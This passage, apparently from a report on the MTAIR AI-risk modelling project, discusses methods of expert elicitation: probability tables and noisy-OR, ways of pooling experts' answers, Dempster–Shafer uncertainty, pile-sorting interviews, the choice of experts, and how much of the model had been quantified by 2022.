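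In a hypothetical model, a yes-or-no node has five yes-or-no inputs. An expert would have to give 2⁵ = 32 probabilities for this node, one for each combination of inputs. Twenty such nodes would need 640 probabilities. At two minutes each, one expert would need about 21 hours, not counting breaks or explanations.

Two minutes may be optimistic, because for each answer the expert has to imagine five conditions at once, for instance that hardware keeps improving, companies race, no government steps in, few breakthroughs remain and brain simulation has failed. The next question changes one of the five. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) warn in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* that experts under this burden often tire and become more prone to bias. Werner and colleagues report that people answering conditional questions also confuse the probability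 of X given Y with the probability of Y given X, and overestimate the probability of X given Y when they think Y causes X.

Modellers have several standard ways to reduce the number of questions. The table applies them to the node with five inputs.

| Method | Numbers needed | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 32 | Nothing |
| Pruning: drop the weakest input | 16 | Any effect of that input |
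| Surjective independence: put the inputs in groups of two and three, and let each group act separately | 12 | Interactions between the groups |
| Independence of causal influences: let every input act separately | 10 | Interactions between inputs |
| Divorcing: combine three inputs into one intermediate node by a logical rule | 8 | Differences between cases that the rule treats alike |
| Noisy-OR: let each true input bring about the result with its own probability | 5 | Interactions, and results without a listed cause |
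| Simple canonical model: combine all five inputs by one logical rule | 2 | Everything except whether the rule is satisfied |

One such shortcut, noisy-OR, can distort an expert's opinion. It treats each true input as a separate possible cause, so the result fails to occur only if every true input fails to cause it. Suppose an expert thinks that a serious accident alone would have a 0.1 probability of making a government halt an HLMI project, and that a leak of the project's plans alone would have the same probability. If both happen, noisy-OR gives a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The expert may believe that the two together would almost certainly force a halt, but noisy-OR cannot represent that belief. Drury and colleagues consider the assumption of separate influences usually too strong for complex systems, and they propose the grouped version in the table as a compromise.

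With noisy-OR, the twenty invented nodes would need 100 numbers and a little over three hours. Many modellers accept such compromises and rely heavily on experts. In a review of environmental risk models that Drury and colleagues cite, 18 of the 69 models with a stated source for their numbers used expert judgment without learning from data, and another 41 combined the two. So the number of questions alone did not rule out an elicitation for MTAIR, especially since Analytica accepts formulas in place of tables. But somebody has to decide which inputs act separately and which logical rule applies, and these decisions add claims about structure that experts may also dispute.

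MTAIR could also have asked experts for only some of the probabilities. Drury and colleagues cite British government guidance that formal elicitation is "costly in time and resource" and that analysts should begin with less formal estimates, which help them choose which quantities need the full procedure. MTAIR could have entered its own rough numbers, found the nodes that most affected the result, and asked experts only about those. The project would still have had to settle what its terms meant, but it would have learned which ones most needed a clear definition.

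### What averaging does to the answers

In the earlier two-expert example, averaging at each node gave 0.40 and averaging the final probabilities gave 0.36, but the gap can be much larger.

Suppose that a catastrophe requires two steps, the second of which can happen only after the first. One expert gives the first step a probability of 0.9 and the second, if the first has happened, a probability of 0.1. Another expert gives 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two steps, both experts arrive at a 0.09 chance of catastrophe. If the builders average the answers at each node, they enter 0.5 and 0.5, and the model returns 0.25. That is almost three times the figure on which both experts agree. (These numbers are invented too.)

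The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures whether the two answers tend to be high together. Here the expert with the high answer on one step has the low answer on the other, so the covariance is negative (0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09). The error can also go the other way. If one expert gives 0.9 to both steps and the other gives 0.1 to both, their results are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging by node again gives 0.25, which is too low.

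Averaging experts' probabilities node by node could therefore change the one number they agree on and hide their disagreements about the steps, which MTAIR wanted to understand.

The builders could instead average each expert's probabilities for complete outcomes. In the first example there are three:

| Outcome | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first step does not happen | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
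| Only the first step happens | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Both steps happen | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

This preserves the shared answer of 0.09. It also implies a probability of 0.18, instead of 0.5, for the second step once the first has happened, because the expert who thought the first step likely now counts for more. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) argues for this approach using the example of doctors who have each seen different patients. The ideal source would be one doctor who had seen all of them, and under certain assumptions, a weighted average of the doctors' complete distributions gives the same answer as pooling their patients' records. The argument is weaker for AI risk because researchers in the field have mostly read the same arguments and do not have separate sets of cases.

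Averaging complete distributions can also create a dependence that no expert believes in. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give an example with two events that both experts consider independent. One expert gives each event a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The averaged probabilities are 0.65 and 0.55. If the events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.358, but the averaged chance of both is 0.365. This small difference means that learning about one event changes the estimate of the other, so the diagram needs an arrow between them that neither expert would draw.

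A different formula, the logarithmic pool, multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome, takes a root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It keeps two independent events independent, but Pennock and Wellman show that it generally fails to do so when both events influence a third, a common arrangement in MTAIR's diagram. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, no way of combining beliefs always preserves a structure that every expert agrees on.

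The two-step example shows another weakness of the logarithmic pool, whose result depends on how the outcomes are grouped. It gives a 0.19 chance of catastrophe when applied to the three outcomes in the table, but 0.09 when applied only to whether the catastrophe happens. Averaging avoids this problem, but its result depends on whether the experts are combined before or after updating on new evidence. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula avoids both problems. Some statisticians reply that a group's combined distribution is not one person's belief, so it need not behave like one.

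*Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) summarises a two-stage remedy from Bradley, Dietrich and List, in which the group first settles the diagram and then pools the conditional probabilities within it. This supports MTAIR's decision to deal with structure before numbers. But if the group pools by simple averaging, the two-step example again gives 0.25, because this still averages one step at a time.

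The simplest solution, which MTAIR's plans allowed, is to run the model separately for each expert and report the spread of results. This works only if every expert answers every node, but the team expected to need different experts for different questions, including machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists and evolutionary biologists. If a biologist answers only the nodes about evolution, the team can't run the model on those answers alone and has to combine people's answers node by node.

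### Formats for uncertainty

The team planned that, when it did ask for probabilities, it would also ask how confident the experts were in them. Two experts can both give a claim a probability of 0.3, one after years of work on the question and the other as little more than a guess. The team would record either a level of confidence next to each best guess or a distribution over the possible outcomes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from a later project, describes using a similar format, asking experts for a best guess and a confidence interval on each parameter.

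The team expected some answers to change the diagram. In its example, an expert gives one distribution for the rate of hardware progress if AI systems short of HLMI speed up the economy, and another if they do not. This answer reveals a missing arrow from economic growth to hardware progress, an effect the team knew its hardware module omitted. But if the team added the arrow partway through an elicitation, experts who had already given a single distribution for hardware progress would have to answer again.

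For the calculation, the team thought it would need second-order distributions, or probability distributions over probability estimates. In each Monte Carlo round, the computer would first draw a probability for the claim and then use it to draw whether the claim is true. With a single claim, the extra draw doesn't change the overall result, so an expert who thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 gets the same result as one who says 0.3.

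It does make a difference when the same doubt affects several nodes. Suppose that two steps both have a probability of 0.1 if AI systems are easy to correct and 0.5 if they are hard to correct, and that the expert considers these cases equally likely. The chance of both steps is the average of 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13. If the computer draws the two probabilities independently, it gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The team would therefore have had to ask how an expert's doubts relate to one another, as well as how large they are. (The 2023 model used second-order distributions for the spread of estimates among experts.)

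The team had not fully settled on this approach and named several alternatives. Imprecise probabilities let an expert give a range, such as 0.1 to 0.4, without saying which values within it are more likely. Dempster–Shafer theory separates the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it and treats the remainder as ignorance. Subjective logic uses a similar division into belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

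Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains Dempster–Shafer theory with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one face in six, so the "belief" in a star is 1/6. Only two faces are known to be blank, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. Somebody who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the visible faces. Lohn instead writes the state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to 1: evidence for (1/6), evidence against (2/6) and ignorance (3/6).

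Under this scheme, two experts could both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.25 and hold very different views. One might assign 0.25 for, 0.75 against and nothing to ignorance. The other might assign 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 to ignorance, which also gives 0.25 because a quarter of the evidence there is points to catastrophe. The second expert knows almost nothing about the matter and considers catastrophe almost entirely plausible, yet both would give the same answer if asked only for a probability.

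Such answers are also difficult to combine. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32, because neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. If the rest is confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the most common method, Dempster's rule, gives about 0.04. Yager's rule, which turns conflict between the experts into ignorance, gives a belief of 0.03 but a plausibility of 0.32. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful when they have read the same papers. Lohn acknowledges that the results can be strange, and that experts would still be trying to quantify something nobody can know.

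MTAIR also faced a practical obstacle. Each Monte Carlo round has to set a yes-or-no node to true or false, and an expert's ignorance does not indicate how often to choose either. Second-order distributions fit the software more easily, and the team said it preferred them for their simplicity and usefulness for decisions.

### Doubts about the model itself

Other doubts do not belong to any node. The team called them meta-uncertainties and defined them as factors that a rational decision-maker should take into account when using the model, but that do not correspond to a specific question within it. It listed:

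- how reliable long-term forecasting is in general
- how reliable expert elicitation is, both in general and in this project
- whether the structure of the model is right
- whether the team chose the right reference classes, meaning the past cases with which it compared AI
- cognitive biases
- unknown unknowns

The team planned to include these in the model explicitly. For instance, someone who considers long-term forecasting very unreliable could use that as a factor to reduce confidence in the rest of the model's conclusions.

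The post gives no formula for adjusting the model's estimate to reflect a user's confidence in the model, and the choice of formula affects the result. Less confidence in the model does not always mean a lower risk estimate. Suppose the model gives a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and a user gives that estimate a weight of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 must go to an estimate made without the model. If that second estimate is 5 percent, the result falls to 20 percent, but if it is 50 percent, the result rises to 38 percent.

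Lohn's method instead discounts an unreliable expert by multiplying the evidence for and against by the expert's reliability and counting the rest as ignorance. With a reliability of 0.3, an answer of 0.2 for and 0.8 against becomes 0.06 for, 0.24 against and 0.7 ignorance. The evidence for is still a fifth of the total evidence, so the implied probability stays at 0.2. In MTAIR's model, this method would leave the headline number unchanged and add the ignorance figure as a warning.

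The items on the list also overlap. Cognitive biases are one reason elicitation can be unreliable, so a user who discounts for both may count the same problem twice. Even small discounts add up, and six separate reductions of 10 percent each would bring the weight on the model down to about 53 percent. The weights are also judgments about questions that nobody can soon check, so they have the same difficulty they are supposed to correct for.

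### The case for asking sooner

A reader who commented on the post thought the same difficulties made elicitation more pressing. The reader argued that assessments of AI risk depend on expert testimony more than those in many other fields, yet the field is so unsettled that it is unclear who the experts are. They thought a record of what researchers believe would give people a better basis for discussion, even if it settled nothing directly. The reader said they were very unsure about all this.

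The team replied that it strongly agreed it was "particularly important to do elicitations well", but it did not say that it should hurry. Both sides wanted to map what researchers think, so their positions were fairly close. They could still lead to different decisions about when to ask for numbers. Rough probabilities can help to find a disagreement over meaning. If one researcher says 80 percent and another says 20 percent, the interviewer has an obvious reason to ask what each understood by the question. The risk is that somebody averages the answers and publishes the result before checking what the researchers meant.

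The team chose to begin without asking for probabilities. It tested pile sorting among its own members but had not yet tried it with outside experts. In pile sorting, people group cards labeled with AI terms and explain their choices. The team also acknowledged that the conceptual model might prove more valuable than any quantitative estimates.

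## The pile-sorting interviews and the choice of experts

Pile sorting is the only interview method that the project's post on elicitation describes in detail. Team members David Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble were developing it alongside several other approaches. They liked it because it gets experts talking about terms without forcing a structure on the conversation, and it lets the interviewer respond while the expert is still working.

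### How a session works

The expert starts with a set of movable cards, each with a term from AI or AI safety. The interviewer explains that the terms are related in various ways and asks the expert to group them in whatever way seems useful for understanding what they are. The expert can talk about reasons and doubts while moving the cards, and can add cards for anything that seems missing.

Many terms fit into more than one group, so the interviewer encourages the expert to duplicate cards. An expert might put one copy of "interpretability" (research on seeing inside AI systems) next to "deception", because it could expose a deceptive system, and another next to "neural networks", because those are what interpretability researchers study. (The terms here and below are only illustrations.)

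As the expert sorts the cards into piles, the interviewer asks what the expert takes a term to mean, why certain cards belong together and how the groups relate. The interviewer also asks whether other people would agree. The answer can reveal a dispute even if the project has not interviewed anyone on the other side, though the expert may describe the opposing view badly.

At the end of each interview, the team would have its notes on the main questions and uncertainties, and the final arrangement of the cards. It planned to compare the results between experts and look for conflicting conceptual models. The notes would probably have been more useful than the piles for building the diagram. An influence diagram needs directed arrows, but a pile shows only which terms the expert associates with each other. It also contains no probabilities. Two experts might both group "mesa-optimizer" with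 "deception", one because she expects trained systems to develop hidden goals and conceal them, and the other because he thinks both ideas are unrealistic.

*Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, a handbook Meyer and Booker wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1990, distinguishes studies that need experts' answers from those that need the reasoning behind them. MTAIR wanted the reasoning, which the handbook suggests eliciting through methods such as the verbal protocol, in which the expert thinks aloud, and the verbal probe, in which the interviewer asks about particular points. MTAIR's session combines both with a sorting task. Meyer and Booker also list interviewer bias among the common pitfalls. MTAIR's interviewers belonged to the team that built the diagram, so they might have asked more searching questions about piles that didn't match it, without noticing.

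### How researchers usually analyse pile sorts

The team adapted pile sorting from sociology and anthropology. According to UXmatters' *Revisiting the Pile Sort Method of User Research* (2014), Michael Burton introduced it to anthropology in 1975, when he asked 108 high-school students to group 58 American-English names for roles in whatever way felt right to them. According to MandE NEWS, a site about evaluation methods, website designers use much the same technique, called "card sorting".

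Researchers often ask people to list the items that belong to a subject, then make cards from those lists. In *Sorting it out*, a study of how adolescent refugees in the United States think about food, participants sorted 32 cards made this way. MTAIR's prompt instead gives the expert terms that the team has already chosen. The expert can correct the selection with blank cards, but the chosen terms still suggest what the subject is about. It is normal, however, for researchers to choose some of the cards. In the study described in *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati*, breast milk did not stand out in people's lists of young children's foods, but the researchers added a card for it because of its nutritional importance.

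The usual analysis counts how often participants put two cards in the same pile. For each participant, the analyst records a 1 for every pair of cards that share a pile and a 0 for every other pair, then adds up the results across participants. *Policy, Research and Residents’ Perspectives on Built Environments Implicated in Heart Disease* describes this procedure for 47 people who sorted a set of statements.

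Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla each sort four cards. Ana puts "mesa-optimizer" with "deception" and leaves the other two cards on their own. Ben puts "mesa-optimizer", "deception" and "interpretability" in one pile, and leaves "compute" by itself. Carla makes two piles, one with "mesa-optimizer" and "deception", the other with "interpretability" and "compute". The totals are:

| | Mesa-optimizer | Deception | Interpretability | Compute |
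|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimizer | – | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Deception | 3 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Compute | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Dividing these totals by the number of people gives proportions, so "mesa-optimizer" and "deception" have a similarity of 1, while "interpretability" and "compute" have one of about 0.33. Multidimensional scaling can then place the cards on a flat map, with cards that often share a pile close together. The Kiribati researchers made such maps from their participants' sorts.

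### Why counting suited MTAIR poorly

The team knew of such methods but said they were typically for clearer questions and simpler sorting tasks. It did not explain the problem, but the example above shows part of it. Ana may have paired "mesa-optimizer" with "deception" because she thinks such a system would deceive its overseers. Ben may have put a danger and its possible remedy in one pile. Carla may have separated things that exist today from things she thinks never will. The 3 in the table looks like agreement, although Carla rejects an idea that Ana takes seriously. The team was looking for this kind of disagreement, which would come out only in conversation.

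MTAIR's rules let experts duplicate and add cards, which also makes the totals harder to interpret. If Ben duplicates "interpretability" and puts the copy with "compute", that card counts towards three pairs instead of two, so people who duplicate many cards have more influence on the totals. If Carla adds a card for "regulation", its low score means little because Ana and Ben never had the card. The team could have fixed the problem with added cards by collecting everyone's additions and repeating the exercise with the full set, but this would have required a second appointment with each expert.

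Pair counts lose information even in a simple sort. Suppose Ana puts three cards in one pile while Ben and Carla each keep all three apart. Every pair scores 1. Every pair also scores 1 if Ana joins only one pair, Ben another and Carla the third, although nobody then groups all three cards together. *The analysis of free-sorting data*, a thesis, develops statistics for triples as well as pairs and finds that they provide interpretable information in two existing sets of sorting data, one on fifteen kinship terms.

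A pile-sorting study can both count how people group items and ask them why. For *Sharing Medicine*, researchers in the Dominican Republic gave people 44 cards showing medicines and other household items that could be shared. Each participant sorted the cards three times and then briefly explained the groupings, in a meeting of about half an hour. But people can agree on what a painkiller is even when they disagree about sharing it, whereas the meaning of many AI safety terms is disputed.

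The team had not worked out how to present its results clearly except through long qualitative discussions. Readers might manage to compare five experts this way, but comparing fifty would be hard. One possible addition was a constrained sort, in which the interviewer fixes the piles in advance. The refugees in *Sorting it out* did one after their free sort, dividing foods into those eaten by parents, by children or by both, and those that fit none of these piles. MTAIR wanted to know which concepts people understood and which they debated. It could have asked its experts to divide the terms into "clear", "disputed" and "confused", and simple counts would have partly answered that question.

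Another possibility was a related method, Conceptual Content Cognitive Mapping. UF/IFAS, the agricultural institute of the University of Florida, describes it as a card-sorting method in which people lay out their own mental model of a topic, including how its parts are organised. Researchers can study each person's layout separately or evaluate a sample as a group. Such a layout is closer to an influence diagram than a set of piles is, though someone would still have to decide which way the arrows point.

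### What the team tested

By December 2021, the team had tested its methods only internally, and those tests were continuing. Its post shows the final board from one sample session.

Internal sessions can show whether the instructions make sense and the conversation produces useful notes. They are a weak test of whether the method uncovers unfamiliar ways of thinking, because the team's members had been discussing the same arguments and building the same diagram. The team was unsure it would learn much about the subject from the interviews, and hoped to find out from its own members, outside advisers and the people whose decisions it wanted to inform. It had approached some possible collaborators, and planned to run the sessions it had designed if the feedback was positive.

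There seems to be no public record of a later session with outside experts. The abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* does not mention pile sorting, though some sessions may still have taken place. The expert estimates in the smaller 2023 model came from reviewers of a report by Joe Carlsmith, not from pile-sorting interviews.

The team also said that it was writing a paper on earlier elicitation projects and why they succeeded or failed, but that paper does not seem to have appeared either. Other publications cover some of the same topics. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) discusses the state of expert elicitation in general and the research it still needs. A chapter by Baret for the OECD reviews methods for collecting expert judgments about what AI systems can do, including how many experts a reliable assessment requires and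 how to combine their answers.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a later project by others, suggests that conceptual interviews can be informative. A researcher held 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what their field should do about it. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to standard views than expected, and concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than outsiders might think. The interviewer learned this through ordinary conversation, so the MTAIR team could have learned something from outside experts before deciding how to analyse the cards.

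### Whom the team planned to ask

The team planned to ask different experts about different questions. For disputes about definitions, it looked to AI safety researchers and people in closely related areas. In many cases it also wanted to put the same question to groups from several fields, because these groups may have different conceptual models and so mean different things by the same answer.

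The software could have kept such groups separate. Manheim told Johnston that nodes in Analytica can be "indexed to different viewpoints". This is useful because a combined figure otherwise depends on how many people from each field agree to take part. Suppose twelve safety researchers give a claim an average probability of 0.4 and three machine-learning researchers give it an average of 0.1. The average over all fifteen is 0.34, but it is 0.25 if each field has equal weight.

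Recruitment was likely to be difficult because, as the team pointed out, the most relevant experts are often those at the forefront of the field, whose time is the most valuable. Nuclear analysts had met the same problem decades earlier. Meyer and Booker list several difficulties, including real experts who are too busy to take part as much as the study needs, and studies in which everyone wants to take part, including non-experts. They discuss pay and the intrinsic interest of a study as ways to motivate people. MTAIR had little money to pay experts, but the sorting sessions would have been short. If each took an hour, twenty experts would together have spent about as much time as one expert would need to fill in full probability tables for the hypothetical twenty-node model.

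The team wanted to give leading experts more weight than others. It thought that people who lead a field know far more than those who do its routine work, and that the value of earlier elicitations had depended largely on how good their experts were. It hoped its new methods would let it give appropriate weight to the structure that emerged from leading experts' sessions.

Giving one person's view extra weight is harder for a diagram's structure than for a probability, which can be counted twice in an average. If one leading researcher thinks that an arrow belongs in the diagram and three others disagree, the builders have to include it, leave it out, or include it in only some rounds of the Monte Carlo calculation, in which case someone has to choose the proportion. Identifying the leading experts also takes judgment, and a researcher who has produced influential ideas may still be poor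 at predicting which of those ideas will turn out to be right.

The team asked whether experts are good at prediction or mainly at proposing models for others to make predictions about. It saw good reasons to think that generalist forecasters, who practise prediction across many subjects, have an advantage in giving probabilities. For the later, quantitative stage, it was interested in techniques that combine the two groups' contributions. For example, domain experts might explain which developments would make mesa-optimizers more likely, and forecasters would then estimate the probabilities of those developments.

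*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, accepts that some people forecast much better than most but finds it unclear whether generalists outperform experts in the experts' own field. It suggests that domain knowledge may matter a good deal in machine learning, because predicting a model's abilities requires understanding how they change with its size. Skill on short-term questions may also not carry over to MTAIR's long-term ones.

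Suitable experts are still scarce. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both a particular area of risk and how AI is developing, and that such people are even rarer than experts in one area. They discussed using human forecasters as a partial substitute, and using language models to simulate experts, with a structured procedure like the one researchers use with people.

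### What reviewers and readers contributed

The project's documented outside input was less formal. Its introductory post thanks eight people by name for feedback and discussion on the project, and five for comments on the posts. Rohin Shah is on both lists, so twelve people are named in all. Several others preferred not to be named. The twelve include Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and Ozzie Gooen, who made the estimation program Guesstimate. Three of the twelve worked or had worked at the Applied Physics Laboratory, which originally funded the project. Most of the others came from AI safety or neighbouring communities. The acknowledgments do not describe each person's feedback or any changes that followed.

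Readers' comments, which Manheim counted as a form of elicitation, are easier to trace. The team considered requests for comments one of its most useful ways to get feedback on the model. But the post on failure modes, which covers the model's main results, received no comments on the Alignment Forum. Readers may have agreed with it, had no time for it or lost interest by the seventh post, and an interviewer could have asked them which.

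Comments still had some advantages over sorting sessions. The reader who found three possible meanings in the node about "easy marginal intelligence improvements" could see its exact wording. Someone sorting cards with short terms would have had less chance to notice the problem. Comments are also public, so other readers can correct them, and they take little of the team's time. But commenters respond to a structure the team has already drawn, so a person who would have divided the subject differently is more likely to suggest an extra arrow than a different diagram. In a pile sort, participants make their own groupings before they see anyone else's.

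Comments and reviews don't represent expert opinion as a whole. Most people who read eight long posts on catastrophic risk from AI already take the subject seriously, and someone who thinks the idea is confused has little reason to spend time improving the diagram. Machine-learning researchers may therefore disagree about a node even when every commenter agrees on it.

Selection also occurs among people who are concerned about AI. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a post about the 17 interviews, objected that the sample had too many technical researchers and too many people with ties to large AI laboratories or to the funder Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought such people were generally more optimistic than those at several other AI safety organisations. If so, a project that interviews only people who worry about AI might estimate a higher risk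 than the wider research community would, but a lower one than AI safety researchers as a whole would.

A larger sample does not remove the problem if the entry criteria favour one side. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. Of its 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. This is a sensible test of knowledge, but a machine-learning researcher who examined the arguments, found them weak and went back to other work would probably fail it. (The study covers many kinds of risk, including overreliance on AI and failures of governance, so its experts do not necessarily expect a catastrophe.)

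MTAIR's plan to consult several fields would have helped with this in collecting probabilities, but it intended to rely mainly on the AI safety community to settle what the terms meant. The people most likely to think the concepts made sense would then have defined the nodes, and an evolutionary biologist who joined later would have had to give probabilities for claims written in someone else's terms.

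## What had been quantified by the 2022 report

The clearest account of how much the large model could calculate is in the comments on the team's post about the paths to HLMI. A reader who thought the series deserved more attention proposed a website for it. The site would first show the whole diagram, with collapsible sections and an explanation that appears over each node. Later, it would add numbers to the nodes and mathematical relationships to the arrows, so visitors could enter their own figures and see the results change.

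A team member replied that the software already worked this way. The diagram could expand and collapse, and it displayed a description when someone pointed at a node, although not all the descriptions had been filled in. Users could enter their own numbers and get updated calculations. The team had also built a dashboard for this, but left it out of the posts because they were mostly about the qualitative map. The team member also wrote that the project had not yet done the formal elicitation or much of the quantitative work. There were also quite a few areas that nobody had looked into enough, because everyone was working on other parts of the model.

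The dashboard could work despite these gaps. A spreadsheet recalculates when someone changes a cell, whether the other cells contain measurements or guesses. A working dashboard means the team had connected at least some inputs to some outputs, but the reply does not mention which outputs it displayed or where the starting values came from.

### Module by module

The team could draw a node without a way to calculate its value. It could also have a formula for the node but no numbers to put into it, or numbers that its own members had chosen. An elicited value, by contrast, is one that an outside expert gave in answer to a planned question.

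The table sorts the main modules on this basis, using the 2021 posts. A "working formula" is a rule explicit enough to give a result once someone supplies the inputs. For entries marked "not documented", the Analytica file may still have contained something the team did not describe.

| Module | Published diagram | Working formula | Placeholder or team estimate | Value elicited from outside experts |
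|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | Yes | Yes: naive Bayes | Not documented | Not documented |
| Hardware | Yes | Yes: budget ÷ cost of compute | Government project at 1% of the richest country's output | Not documented |
| Routes to HLMI and timelines | Yes | In part: software for two routes missing | 9% a year for a new method; 0.9% or 0.3% for HLMI in 2022 | Not documented |
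| Takeoff | Yes | In part: software and hardware feedback only separately | Provisional ranges for "few" and "intermediate" breakthroughs | Not documented |
| Learned optimization | Yes | In part: four conditions joined by AND | Not documented | Not documented |
| Safety research | Yes | In part: success date against HLMI date | Percentages for an imaginary programme | Not documented |
| Failure modes | Yes | In part: mostly yes-or-no logic | Half of world output as an upper bound | Not documented |
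| Whether HLMI acts as an agent | No: unfinished | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

In the fourth column, the 1 percent for a government project is an assumption the team had a historical reason for, whereas the percentages for the imaginary safety programme are only examples of the sort of answer the team wanted. Someone who found both in the same file would need a note on each to know which to take seriously.

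Even in the timeline module, one of the more developed modules, some parts were still only planned, so the diagram covered more than the calculations did. These parts included the lognormal distributions around the compute anchors and, for brain simulation, the delay between inventing the scanning technology and understanding what the scans show.

### What a reader could calculate

The evolutionary anchor, which estimates how much compute it would take to evolve an HLMI, shows what a formula without numbers looked like. The team broke it down as follows:

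brain compute = years from the first neurons to humans × average number of neurons in the world × compute per neuron per year

environment compute = the same years × average number of animals × compute per year to simulate one animal's surroundings

evolutionary anchor = (brain compute + environment compute) × luck ÷ speed-up

"Luck" allows for the chance that evolution on Earth was unusually fast. It is roughly the number of Earth-like planets that evolve something like a jellyfish for each one that evolves a technological species. The team set it to 1 if there was no especially hard step along the way, or if the only such step depended on Earth's unusual environment. The speed-up reflects how much faster human engineers could run the process.

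This is a usable formula with seven inputs. For one of them, the compute per neuron, the team cited an existing estimate by Joe Carlsmith, whose later report on AI risk supplied the structure of the 2023 model. The team published no value for the anchor as a whole. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored the environment term because they assumed that brains account for nearly all the compute. The team doubted that this holds for very small animals such as worms, so an expert would have to estimate the term.

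The team also described the last step inconsistently, first as dividing by the speed-up factor and later as multiplying by it. The two descriptions can both be right if a thousandfold speed-up counts as 1,000 in one passage and as 0.001 in the other, but checking the calculation requires the file. If someone entered 1,000 there and multiplied, the anchor would be a million times too high. With available compute growing at 30 percent a year, that would delay the hardware for this route by about 53 years.

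One node had a formula for only one of its possible answers. Three of the five anchors depend on the "effective horizon length", the time it takes to tell whether a change to an AI system has made it better or worse. The node asks whether the compute needed for training grows roughly in proportion to this time and to the length of the task. The team had a calculation for "yes" but was uncertain how to model "no", even though it gave a reason to expect "no". Writing a 1,000-page book may take 100 times as long as writing a 10-page one, but learning to write it presumably does not take 100 times as much training. If an expert had given "no" a probability of 0.7, the program would have had no agreed rule to apply in 70 percent of the Monte Carlo rounds.

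The comparison with past developments was closer to complete. The team's estimate from economic history starts with the number of times the world economy doubled before each great transition. It doubled perhaps 2 to 10 times before the Agricultural Revolution, depending on when one starts counting, and about 8 times between then and the Industrial Revolution. Taking 6 for the first period gives two transitions in 14 doublings, or a 14 percent chance per doubling. The team converted this to about 0.7 percent a year, using a growth rate of 3 percent a year. It then adjusted for the absence of a third transition in the 182 years since 1840, which lowered the 2022 figure to 0.3 percent.

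Replacing the 6 with 2 or 10 changes the result only slightly, to between 0.25 and 0.35 percent, because it depends heavily on the long wait since 1840. An elicitation could therefore have skipped this input and used the experts' time elsewhere.

The published numbers are even sufficient for a forecast that the team did not print. In its example based on ambitious scientific projects, the chance of HLMI is 1/110 in 2022, 1/111 in 2023 and so on, reaching 1/138 in 2050. The chance that HLMI does not arrive in any of those years is

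109/110 × 110/111 × … × 137/138 = 109/138 ≈ 0.79

This leaves a 21 percent chance of HLMI by the end of 2050. The same calculation with the figures from economic history gives about 8 percent. Neither is the model's forecast, which also has to give weight to the six routes and the extrapolation of current trends. The 21 percent is based on a list of only three projects. If hardware drives progress in algorithms, the calculation also needs a figure for how many years of work on something like nuclear energy correspond to one doubling of compute for AI. The team explained why the model needed this conversion but gave no figure for it.

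The team still had to combine these pieces to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Different members had built different modules, and in August 2021 Daniel Eth was still leading the work of joining them. The team acknowledged that the timeline module could not always provide later modules with the type of HLMI that had arrived. In the introductory post, the team wrote that the model would include estimates of HLMI timelines and takeoff speed "when complete", and labelled its picture of the quantitative version "notional".

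### What the summary report added

The abstract of the June 2022 report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, lists the subjects of the second to seventh posts in the same order, from analogies to failure modes. It does not list elicitation, the subject of the eighth post.

The team did describe the software more confidently than before. In 2021, David Manheim had called the project "an attempt to convert" the map into a software-based model, whereas the 2022 abstract refers to an "initial software-based implementation". Both descriptions say that the software can incorporate probability estimates, but neither mentions any that it already contained. The abstract gives no date for HLMI, no probability of catastrophe and no judgment on whether filling in the whole model would be feasible. If the team had obtained a probability of catastrophe from outside experts, it would probably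 have mentioned it there.

The report's stated purpose was also more modest than the long-term plan from 2021. In the introductory post, the team had aimed for rough probabilities that would help people make decisions. In the report's abstract, the team still mentioned decision support as a possible use, but it hoped to improve discussion by gathering scattered debates into one coherent presentation, which a map can do without numbers.

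The "engagement with experts" in the abstract seems to have been the feedback on drafts and the readers' comments of 2021. There is no sign that it included values for the nodes. The post on paths to HLMI thanks six people by name for feedback, including Lukas Finnveden, Jennifer Lin and Ben Snodin, who are not in the introductory post's acknowledgments.

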